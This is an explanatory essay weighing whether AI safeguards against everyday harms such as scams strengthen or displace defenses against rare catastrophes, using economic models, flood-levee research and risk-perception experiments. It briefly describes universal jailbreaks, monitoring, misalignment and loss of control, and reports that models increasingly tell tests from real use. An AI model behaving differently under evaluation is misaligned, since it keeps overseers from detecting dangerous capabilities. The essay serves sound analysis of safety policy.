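# Do safeguards against common AI harms strengthen or displace defenses against rare catastrophes?

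## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) try to prevent harms that differ enormously in size and frequency. Criminals use AI models to write scam messages every day, while an AI-assisted pandemic has never happened but could kill millions. Suppose one of these companies has money for one more safety team. The team could work on everyday abuse, such as scams, sexual images of people who never consented to them, and small-time hacking, or on the small chance that somebody will use a model to make a biological weapon. The company has to weigh these harms against each other and also consider how work on one affects work on the other. A scam team might write software that a weapons team can reuse, or it might take the one engineer who could have built a good weapons filter.

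Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was recruiting for work of this sort in 2025. Its recruiting post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, says the Safeguards team deals with "present day and near future harms", but the new jobs were for specialists who would stop Claude from helping with weapons and serious cyberattacks. Readers argued in the replies about whether a good engineer should take the job.

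A frequent harm is an AI harm that happens often enough for people to count, with each case limited in scale. A rare catastrophe is a failure or misuse of AI that is unlikely in any given year but could kill or ruin very many people. The two sometimes overlap. Break-ins at a dentist's office and a power company may exploit the same software flaw, in which case fixing it for the dentist also protects the power grid.

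A safeguard against frequent harms *builds* defenses if it lowers the chance or the damage of a rare catastrophe. It *crowds out* defenses if it takes money, staff, attention or usefulness from them and leaves them weaker. If a team working to prevent scams takes an engineer from a team working to prevent weapons misuse, and the second team does its work just as well without her, the two have competed for staff but the safeguard hasn't crowded out any defenses. One safeguard can also do some of both, in which case only the net effect matters.

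### The safeguards

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system. AI companies apply some safeguards themselves. A content filter is a separate program, often called a classifier, that blocks requests to a model or answers from it. Anthropic's filters check every turn of a conversation with Opus, a large version of Claude. Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines harmful requests. Both methods can block too much or too little. A false refusal occurs when a filter or model blocks a legitimate request, such as a security engineer's question about a flaw in her own company's software. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer a request its safeguards should stop. A universal jailbreak works across many requests, so one found while trying to get insults from a chatbot may also work on requests about nerve gas.

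Account monitoring examines what a customer does over days or weeks, rather than a single message. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) illustrates the need for it with an attacker who collects personal details from social media, picks out employees of a large company and has a model write each of them a persuasive email. No single step is malicious, and nothing in the requests to the model distinguishes the fraud from marketing, because the plan exists only in the attacker's own code. Reviewing the whole account gives the AI company more evidence, though an attacker can split the work among several accounts. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) describes responses to abuse that range from modifying the prompt to blocking the account.

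Red-teaming is testing a system by trying to make it fail or do harm, so that the developer finds the faults before attackers do. Incident reporting is recording failures and near misses and reporting them to a company, a regulator or a public database. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

A frontier safety framework is a company's written policy linking dangerous capabilities of its most advanced models to required safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from over 100 experts. Most such efforts are voluntary, and Anthropic (2026) describes its own framework as voluntary. As written, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* deliberately covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to the company's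 Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts.

Developers increasingly stack these measures, which the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. If training fails to stop a harmful request, a filter may block it, and if the filter fails, monitoring may still catch the customer who sent it. Stacking makes the question harder to settle because a layer that a company added to stop scams may be the one that stops a catastrophe.

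Some feared catastrophes involve no human attacker. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or uses means that its developer did not intend, and in the extreme case people lose all control of the system. Developers did not design filters on users' requests for this danger, which is partly why the people most worried about misalignment tend to be unenthusiastic about work on misuse.

### Four ways one effort can affect the other

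The most obvious connection is that the two kinds of safeguard can share tools. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) points out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in their training text. Software that finds and removes hateful passages from that text could therefore also find passages on explosives. Someone would still have to set it up to do so, and a shared cause does not guarantee that the same fix will work for both problems.

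Safeguards can share knowledge without sharing software. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that staff saw during limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks, and that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored access. The small failures revealed a gap in the tests that might also have let a worse failure through.

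Work on common harms can displace work on catastrophes by competing with it for money and attention. One reader of Anthropic's recruiting post wrote that most people able to do the job could do something better, such as reducing the risk from misalignment. The pool of such people is small. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) cites estimates that safety work makes up no more than about 2% of AI publications. Talk of extinction can also take attention away from work on present harms, though survey experiments have found that warnings of catastrophe do not distract the public from those harms.

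Safeguards can also have side effects. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if developers train models to refuse to look for bugs in critical software, the people who defend that software lose a good tool, while determined attackers train their own models. Developers can reduce some of these side effects. Anthropic cut unnecessary refusals by 45% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet while, by its own account, keeping strong safeguards against harmful content. Safeguards against misalignment can have side effects too. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that some techniques for making a model follow its user's wishes plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because the user may want to cause a catastrophe.

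### Who believes what

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini hold that the two kinds of work are continuous. They count a project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, whatever the size of the harm. They say many of the catastrophes that researchers describe are "scaled up" versions of harms that others already study; an AI-driven end to democracy, for example, is a larger version of present-day political misinformation. They add that technical work is much easier to do and check on existing systems. They conclude that companies should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

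An obvious worry is that work on catastrophes would then lose priority. Their answer is that it would lose only its *automatic* priority and would still come first wherever it prevents more harm. That is fair, but it assumes that somebody can compare how much harm each kind of work prevents, and they themselves suspect that the comparison would not favor catastrophes. Their case for a single field also doesn't show that a particular fraud filter makes a pandemic less likely, since two teams in the same department may have little to teach each other.

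The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh reaches a similar view from the history of engineering. She and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and found that very few dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two thirds proposed or tested concrete fixes. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) expects AI standards to develop as aircraft inspection did, growing into today's strict airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. She expects them to include a confidential database of near misses like the one in aviation. She also argues that visible short-term benefits can sustain political support for spending on long-term risks. Safeguards against common harms would then help build defenses against catastrophe indirectly, through budgets and public trust.

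OpenAI now holds its own version of the continuous view, though it once expected general AI to arrive in a sudden jump, and in 2019 it held back GPT-2 out of caution. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes a series of steadily more useful systems, where the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. The company concedes that such lessons are "useful but not definitive". Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, objected that this outlook inclines the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (reported in Fortune, 2025). His objection matters here because learning from release works best for failures that are common and survivable.

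*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) raises a more technical doubt about continuity. It separates harms caused by a system's competence from those caused by its incompetence. A model that repeats falsehoods from its training data needs to become more accurate, while one that is dangerously good at hacking does not, so the two problems favor different research programs. But this distinction doesn't line up with the one between frequent and rare harms, since a fluent scam email is also a harm from competence. Continuity may well hold for scams but fail for false answers.

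Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, meaning a society's capacity to deal with harm when it comes. They think that refusal training is inherently brittle and that the main defenses belong at later stages of an attack. Against fraudulent email, that means scanning incoming mail and protecting browsers and operating systems. They argue that hardening computers and infrastructure in this way would also protect against a misaligned system, presumably because it would have to get past the same defenses as a human attacker. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) extend the argument to biology, where they say better screening of orders for synthetic genetic material helps whether or not the person ordering had help from AI. They think governments neglect such measures because many bodies must pass laws, find money and cooperate to carry them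 out, whereas the executive alone can restrict a few AI companies.

They think a measure that reduces one risk can worsen another. Wide release of powerful models would, in their view, strengthen ordinary defenders but could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They accept that tradeoff because they regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. A reader who thinks it likely has much less reason to accept it. Their advice to the company with one team to hire might well be to spend the money outside the company.

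Some safety researchers take a third position, that work against misuse is worth doing mainly if its methods transfer to misalignment. One reply to *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* argued bluntly for working on something else, because blocking misuse of Anthropic's own service leaves attackers free to use other companies' models, stolen models, or models that anyone can download, while progress on misalignment is more likely to benefit several companies at once. The recruiter answered that good safeguards at one company push its rivals to do better, and cited Anthropic's influence on the recruiter's own earlier work at Google DeepMind. Another reader thought the main case for the job was transfer, both of methods and of the politics around them, and thought it reasonable to expect a good deal of transfer from someone aiming for it. This exchange was about safeguards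 against *catastrophic* misuse. A scam filter is even further from misalignment, so the case for working on one would depend even more on transfer.

### The missing comparison

Showing that a safeguard builds defenses requires comparing the risk of catastrophe with the safeguard to the risk without it. Showing crowding out requires knowing how the money and staff would otherwise have been used, and whether the budget was fixed. The conclusions of formal economic models depend on that last point. A before-and-after record can't establish either effect. If a company hires a fraud team and its weapons filter improves in the same year, the fraud team may have helped, or the company may have grown richer and spent more on both.

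Researchers can test the effect of an AI model directly for some narrower questions. In what Bengio and colleagues call an uplift study, some people attempt a task with an AI model and others attempt it with, for example, only the internet. The difference in their results measures what the model added. Nobody can run this comparison for catastrophes, and waiting to see whether one happens is nearly useless as a test. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a safeguard halves that to 0.5%. The chance of no catastrophe over ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, without the safeguard and 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%, with it. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore only about 1.05 times as likely if the safeguard works as if it does nothing.

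Insurers can estimate the odds of a car accident because they have records of millions of similar ones. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI catastrophes have no comparable set of past cases and no precise model from which to calculate the odds, so estimates rest on personal judgment and often differ by orders of magnitude. This leaves indirect evidence: experiments on models and people, tests of safeguards already in use, near misses, the histories of other fields, and expert opinion.

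Expert opinion is the quickest of these to collect. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 from 24 kinds of AI risk, assuming that governments and organizations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. They put every risk at 5% or higher, and weapons and cyberattacks at 12%. Because the experts judged these efforts together, we can't tell from their estimates how much a fraud filter contributes compared with a weapons filter. Direct tests of models can miss dangerous capabilities because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

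## What economic and safety theory predicts

### A model with two parts

A safeguard against a frequent harm can address only some of the ways a catastrophe might happen. Some catastrophes share their causes with frequent harms, such as an attack on a power grid through a common software flaw. Others have causes of their own, and a model that hides its aims from its developer might be one. If S is the yearly chance of the first kind and D is the yearly chance of the second, the total yearly chance of a catastrophe is S + D.

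Suppose a company adds a safeguard against a frequent harm. The safeguard cuts S by a fraction r, but it also raises D by a fraction k because it takes staff and money from other work. The total becomes S(1 − r) + D(1 + k), a reduction of rS − kD. On balance, the safeguard therefore strengthens defenses against catastrophes if rS is greater than kD, and displaces them if kD is greater.

The safeguard lowers the total chance of catastrophe only if S makes up more than k/(r + k) of that total. In an invented example, r is 30%, k is 10% and the total is 1% a year before the safeguard, so S must be more than a quarter of the total. If S is 0.4%, the safeguard takes 0.12 percentage points off S and adds 0.06 to D, so the total falls by 0.06 points. If S is only 0.1%, the safeguard takes off 0.03 and adds 0.09, so the total rises by 0.06 points.

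In this model, k can be zero or negative. If the company hires new people for the scam team and leaves the weapons team alone, k is zero and any transfer is a gain. If success against scams won the company a bigger safety budget, k could be negative. S may also be small. The idea that S is large has a long history in workplace safety, where the "injury triangle" treats minor accidents and deaths as products of the same causes, but whether AI harms follow that pattern is an open question.

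### Harms that a company can count

The economics of pay gives one reason to expect a positive k. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying schoolteachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers paid this way may work harder, but they may also stop teaching whatever the test leaves out, such as curiosity and clear writing. In 1989 a school in South Carolina caught a teacher passing test answers to students to improve her own rating.

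In the simplest version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort between one task that the employer can measure and one that the employer can't. The worker finds an extra hour on either task equally burdensome. If the employer pays a bonus for measured output, only the measured task earns extra money, so the worker abandons the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage with no bonus is therefore best when the whole job is worthless without the unmeasured task, even if the worker doesn't mind financial risk. The proof assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the employer prefers, which seems true of most people who go into AI safety.

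An AI company can count the scam accounts it closes but not the pandemics it helps prevent. If managers promote staff for measurable results, engineers will drift towards fraud prevention, even if nobody decides that weapons matter less. Weapons safeguards can be partly measured, because testers can count the jailbreaks that get past a filter, but they can't tell whether any of those jailbreaks would have led to an attack. Misalignment is probably harder still to measure, so work on it may lose the most from this drift.

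The same model predicts the opposite result when work on one task makes the other easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the best bonus for the measured task is then larger, because it also encourages work on the unmeasured one. An engineer who builds a system for searching the histories of suspected fraudsters can search the same histories for questions about pathogens with little extra work. Rewarding her for catching fraud might well improve the defenses against weapons.

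Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy for drift is to put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, so that a bonus for the first can't pull anyone away from the second. This conflicts with Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case against separate teams. But Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the remedy from a model that, by design, leaves out any benefit from one person doing both tasks. If a company's fraud and weapons teams have a lot to teach each other, separating them would sacrifice some of that learning, and the size of the loss can't be calculated from the proof.

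### Catastrophes that compete with each other

When projects are large, a government cannot rely on the rule of funding every project whose benefit exceeds its cost, as Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes*. They imagine two catastrophes that will certainly strike at a known future date, each of which would halve consumption. People would give up at most 40% of their consumption, now and at that date, to prevent one of the two. Preventing each catastrophe costs 35%, so the rule would fund both projects.

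Yet people should pay to prevent only one. They would give up at most 60% of their consumption to prevent both, well short of twice the 40% they would give up to prevent one alone. The second catastrophe does the most harm to people the first has already made poor, so it is less harmful if the first is prevented. Preventing the second is then worth only a third of their remaining consumption, less than the 35% it costs. Martin and Pindyck score the outcomes at −5 for preventing neither, −4.73 for both and −4.62 for one.

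Preventing small catastrophes can crowd out preventing a large one in the same way. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, preventing each small catastrophe costs 0.5% of consumption and is worth 1%. Putting these numbers into their formula shows that society should spend 5% to prevent a large catastrophe only if doing so is worth at least about 8.7%. Without the small ones, anything above 5% would be enough. But in the same example, if society left the large catastrophe alone, it would prevent about 34 small ones and spend nearly 16% of its consumption on them. Everyday safeguards such as fraud teams cost far less, so the example doesn't prove that they crowd out defenses against disaster. Martin and Pindyck say that the ordinary rule, which is to prevent a catastrophe whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, works for projects that are small and few. It also works at any size if well-being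 is logarithmic in consumption, meaning that losing 1% of consumption hurts a rich person and a poor person equally.

This crowding out also differs from the teachers' case, where a bonus for test scores leads people to neglect something their employer wanted. In Martin and Pindyck's examples, society leaves the large catastrophe alone because that is the best it can do.

They apply the method to seven real dangers, using estimates they describe as speculative. They estimate that floods strike about once every six years and reduce consumption by around 1% each time, while a climate catastrophe has a 0.4% chance of happening each year and would reduce consumption by about 20%. They find that a society moderately averse to risk should prevent floods and storms but not the climate catastrophe, while a strongly averse one should prevent floods and the climate catastrophe but not storms. Two governments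 could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to prioritize frequent or rare harms.

Their method also covers policies that reduce more than one danger. If one policy would reduce both nuclear and biological terrorism, they separate the part of each danger that the policy removes from the part it leaves, then treat the removable parts as one project with one cost. Splitting AI catastrophe into S and D works in much the same way. If a fraud safeguard also removes some catastrophic risk, counting only its effect on fraud will undervalue it.

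### Protection that enlarges the disaster

The argument so far has assumed that every catastrophe is the same size and that a safeguard can change only its likelihood. Flood control shows why that may be too simple. In *Human Adjustment to Floods*, the geographer White (1945) called floods "acts of God" but flood losses "largely acts of man". Rivers in most of the United States had changed little, but people had moved into their path. White criticized federal policy for considering little except whether a protective structure would be worth its cost, and for neglecting other ways of living with floods. He did not object to levees as such, and he considered New Orleans a wise adjustment, though it did business behind its levee with the river high above the streets.

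Later geographers called the trap he had described the "levee effect". A levee stops small floods, so people build houses behind it and stop preparing. When a flood does come over the top, it destroys far more than it would have before the levee was built. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) estimates that new American levees raised the rate of house building by more than 50% compared with unprotected areas, an effect that faded but lasted for decades. *When risk reduction backfires* (Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito, 2026) reviews 56 case studies, of which about 70% found conclusive evidence of the levee effect or of similar effects from measures such as insurance, and only about 5% found it absent or reduced.

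Those percentages probably overstate the support for the theory. Researchers tend to study places where they already suspect the effect, and 43% of the studies measured only how many people or buildings were in harm's way. Fusinato and colleagues point out that a growing town behind a levee doesn't prove the effect, since its residents may still be well prepared. UC Davis researchers estimated that the levees in one district on the Mississippi prevent $51 million of flood damage a year, though long-term damage can be far worse when a levee fails than if it had never existed. A district could therefore benefit overall from its levees over a century and still suffer the worst flood in its history.

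The same effect would occur with AI if filters stopped the daily scams and insults, and hospitals, banks and power companies came to trust the model and gave it more to do. A failure that got past the filters would then do more damage. Something close to this happened in 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed computers around the world. In the favorable example above, where the yearly chance of catastrophe fell from 1% to 0.94%, the gain disappears if the safeguard also makes the eventual catastrophe about 6.4% larger. That increase is small compared with a 50% rise in house building, although nobody has measured the equivalent for AI.

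### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, take this line of thought much further. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up she asks for chalk, which will improve her grip but can't save her. Giving it to her only means that she will fall from higher, so a bystander should refuse. They then make a parallel argument about AI from four premises:

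1. A safety failure will certainly occur, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect the world to be.
3. The expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with safety measures than without them.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues find this conclusion implausible and present it as a puzzle, which they think is surprisingly hard to solve.

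This argument doesn't seem to apply to most safeguards against frequent harms. Cappelen and colleagues accept sterilizing surgical instruments and using checklists in aircraft maintenance, because these don't obviously make later failures bigger. They also accept "ordinary mitigation efforts", such as developing an antiviral for somebody whom an AI system is about to infect, unless those efforts speed up the development of more powerful AI. That exception could cover many ordinary safeguards. For example, a bank won't buy a chatbot that helps thieves, so a scam filter may win the bank's business, and the revenue may help pay for a more powerful model. On this view, the filter could make a later failure bigger. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI which seems safe will attract more funding and so become dangerous sooner. Kasirzadeh relies on the same goodwill, but hopes that visible benefits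 will sustain spending on long-term risks.

Optimists argue that failure isn't certain because safety may improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, which can only be made so reliable. They add that near-perfect safety requires increasingly fine control, while causing damage requires none. They think using AI to defend against AI wouldn't help much either, because attack and defense would take turns in the lead, and a single period with attack ahead could be enough for failure.

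These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but the argument requires failure to be certain, even when its premises about damage and power are relaxed into expectations. Suppose instead that safety measures halve the chance that a catastrophic failure ever happens. The measures would then be a mistake only if the failure were more than twice as bad as it would have been without them, which is possible but would have to be shown.

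Holists, as the authors call them, think it is a mistake to focus on the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but you should still save it. The authors agree about this case but doubt that AI resembles it, since nobody can be sure that the later disasters are coming. They add that losing the village might frighten the town into protecting itself. Small AI failures may likewise serve as warnings, and preventing them may breed complacency. This worry is strongest for safeguards that hide harms. A filter that blocks scams but also reports how many people attempted them preserves much of the warning.

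A third group would concentrate on limiting the damage when AI fails. The paper argues that undoing harm is usually harder than causing it, and that mitigation may change when failures happen. As an invented example, suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure, so a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If mitigation makes the failure equally likely in year 5 or year 15, the average date is unchanged but the average damage rises to 125 units.

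They concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea. With handles, the climber will go higher and so have further to fall, but she can also grab one as she falls. The hardened computers and infrastructure that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend look like handles, because they would still be in place if a powerful system went wrong. A filter on one company's chatbot looks more like chalk, since it makes the product more attractive but does nothing once a dangerous model is running somewhere else.

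### Whether attention runs out

Attention could be scarce even where money isn't. The best-known argument about this is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, which is the reverse of the worry about scam teams. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out as two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second is that if it does those things, it distracts from the harm that AI causes now.

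For each effect attributed to talk of extinction, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from current harms. Much of the distraction argument fails on causation. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the almost eightfold growth in generative AI investment, to $25.2 billion. Executives have dominated policy debates in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they usually did so by playing down risks. The argument also assumes that any attention one risk gains is lost to another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that regulating current harms may also reduce existential risk. They do accept some tradeoffs. For example, removing bias and abuse from training data might be a priority for someone worried about present harms but useless to someone worried about extinction.

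The claim that everyday harms distract from catastrophes makes the same assumption about attention and has to pass the same test. Swoboda and colleagues note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. They take this to show that talk of catastrophe hadn't pushed out present concerns. It's also weak evidence that present concerns had pushed out catastrophe, because the reasons Newsom gave for the veto were the burden on companies and the bill's neglect of smaller models, not a lack of time or interest. Their broader evidence is that concern about present harms held steady or grew while talk of extinction spread. But both could have grown because AI was in the news, and concern about present harms might have grown faster without the competition.

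Swoboda and colleagues also examine the "argument from human frailty", in which AI can threaten humanity only through familiar human failings such as carelessness, greed and malice. On this view, society already has good reasons to restrain those failings, so it has little need to spend much on scenarios of AI takeover. If that were right, S would be nearly the whole of the risk, D would be close to zero, and ordinary safeguards would almost always build defenses.

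Their objections are mostly persuasive. Several research groups could each behave sensibly and still produce something dangerous between them. A defender can call that a human failing too, perhaps of coordination, but if every possible disaster counts as human frailty, the advice to reduce frailty is empty. Making it useful requires working out which failings lead to catastrophe, and that may mean studying the same scenarios people would neglect if they accepted the argument. Two harms can also share a cause without sharing a remedy. Carelessness may lead both to a biased hiring tool and to losing control of a superintelligence, but people can correct the hiring tool after it fails, while they may get only one attempt with the superintelligence. In the model's terms, S could be large while r stays small.

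### Three quantities to estimate

The shared part of the risk (S), the transfer from everyday safeguards to that part (r) and the diversion from everything else (k) therefore have to be estimated from evidence. An error in any of them can change the conclusion. If k stays at 10% but r is 5% instead of 30%, shared causes must make up more than two thirds of the total risk for the safeguard to help on balance. If r stays at 5% and k is only 1%, they must make up more than one sixth.

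Researchers can estimate r by training a model or building a filter against a common harm and then testing it on a dangerous one. Estimating k requires budgets and staffing records. S is the hardest to estimate because there are no past AI catastrophes to sort by cause.

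## Experiments and surveys on attention and judgement

A safeguard against frequent harms might draw attention away from catastrophes, so attention is part of k. It is the easiest part to study, because researchers can show people news about AI and then ask what worries them.

### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. All the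 texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants in the first experiment rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in the second experiment and asked all three questions in the third. The table gives the effect of reading about extinction on the average rating.

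| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by luck. After they corrected for this, the results still clearly showed that the warnings raised ratings of existential harm in both experiments and of immediate harm in the first. The fall of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction in the table, and after correction it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). It didn't reappear in the third experiment, where a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a fall of more than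 about 0.2 points is unlikely.

People who read about extinction therefore kept worrying about bias and job losses, which participants overall thought more likely than extinction. But the treatment was weak. Reading five headlines moved ratings of existential harm by only about a quarter of a point, so any drop in concern about other harms would probably be even smaller. Participants could also raise both ratings without giving anything up, which a manager dividing up a budget can't do.

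The blog post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* treats the result as refuting the distraction claim and recommends assuming that such claims are generally false. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes more modestly that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a result about individuals leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

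The worry about scam teams is the reverse, that attention to common harms reduces concern about catastrophe. No published experiment on AI seems to have been designed to test this. Hoes and Gilardi came close, since one of their groups read only about present harms and then rated existential ones. Their article charts that group's ratings, but the main text gives no estimate of the effect, which could be calculated from their published data. That estimate would still only measure the effect of reading about harms. Reading that a company has stopped a harm might reassure people, which could reduce their concern about catastrophe in a way that bad news doesn't.

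The observational evidence also addresses only whether attention is drawn away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues draw on an analysis of what happened after warnings of extinction filled the news in spring 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI that October still dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. Google searches for most present harms showed no clear decline, although searches about copyright may have fallen somewhat. But interest in AI was rising anyway, and a foundation may take months to change its priorities.

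### Campaigning on everyday harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want to mobilize the public behind AI regulation. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they tested which risks would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Those about weapons did modestly well, and those about existential risk came last.

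This ranking doesn't show that concern about jobs displaces concern about extinction. Under this method, a message can rise only if another falls, so some theme would rank last even among people who cared deeply about all six. In polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme, and a single message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the average for mental health.

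Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms to create demand for rules that also reduce the most severe risks. Kasirzadeh similarly hopes that visible benefits will sustain long-term spending. There is some evidence that attention to everyday harms creates demand for regulation. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through more than two years of prominent warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025 with news of suicides linked to chatbots. But no one has tested whether this demand leads to rules that also reduce the most severe risks. Parents who sign a petition about chatbots and children may lose interest once a law on that issue passes, and so may lawmakers.

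### Learning from events that happen often

People who deal with frequent harms also learn from them, and the lessons may mislead them about rare ones. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) opens with the example of a parent who looks up a childhood vaccine and reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. The doctor has access to the same figure but has vaccinated many children and probably never seen a seizure, so she may give the danger less weight.

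Hertwig and colleagues had 100 students choose between gambles for small amounts of real money. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Among students who saw the odds written out, 64% took the certain loss. The others had to learn the odds by clicking two buttons, as often as they liked, and watching the outcomes. Only 28% of them took the certain loss. Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, and in every problem the difference was in the direction one would expect if experience made rare events count for less.

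A large part of the reason is that the students stopped clicking too soon. They typically made about 15 draws, or seven for each button, and someone who draws seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an event with a 10% chance per draw. Fox and Hadar (2006) argue in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory* that this is almost the whole explanation. They repeated the experiment with 46 students and also asked them to estimate the odds. The estimates closely matched what each student had seen, and most choices fitted the standard theory, in which people give rare events too *much* weight. On this account, many students chose as they did because they had seen the rare loss seldom or never, not because they ignored it.

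Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, reply that some underweighting remains after accounting for sampling error. Later studies have also found a gap between choices based on reading and choices based on experience, though a smaller one. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, report a meta-analysis in which the gap averaged 18.7 percentage points when one option was safe and 7 when both were risky. For events with a probability of 5% or less, it averaged 13.3 points.

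The dispute affects what a company should do. If missing cases are the whole problem, the company can supply them, for instance by showing its fraud team what red-teamers extracted about weapons. If people discount even the cases they have seen, this will help less. Either way, experience provides less evidence about AI catastrophes than seven clicks provide about a button, since even a decade would probably pass without a catastrophe.

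A weapons team may have the opposite bias. It learns mostly from written threat assessments, and people who read about a rare event tend to give it too much weight. If the fraud team wants to spend less on weapons safeguards and the weapons team wants to spend more, both could be wrong.

Experience of a threat can make people more cautious, rather than indifferent, when it has caused harm. Hertwig and Wulff quote a visitor to Seoul whose fellow guests carried on with breakfast after news of a North Korean missile test. North Korea carried out 147 such tests between 1984 and early 2020, and people had learned to expect that nothing would happen. Yet South Korea responded to COVID-19 faster than most countries, which many observers attribute to its badly handled 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. That outbreak had caused panic and exposed poor infection control. By analogy,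 a fraud team that sees customers lose their savings may become more cautious than one that only sees blocked messages.

### When nothing went wrong

Foam debris regularly struck space shuttles during launch, but they returned safely until a strike in 2003 led to the loss of Columbia. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that organizations find it harder to learn from events like the earlier strikes than from obvious failures. They explain that managers count a near miss as a success and so feel safer, even though luck played a part in the outcome. In one experiment, all participants saw data on failures, but only some read an extra paragraph describing a near miss. This let the researchers compare how safe people felt with the risk implied by the data.

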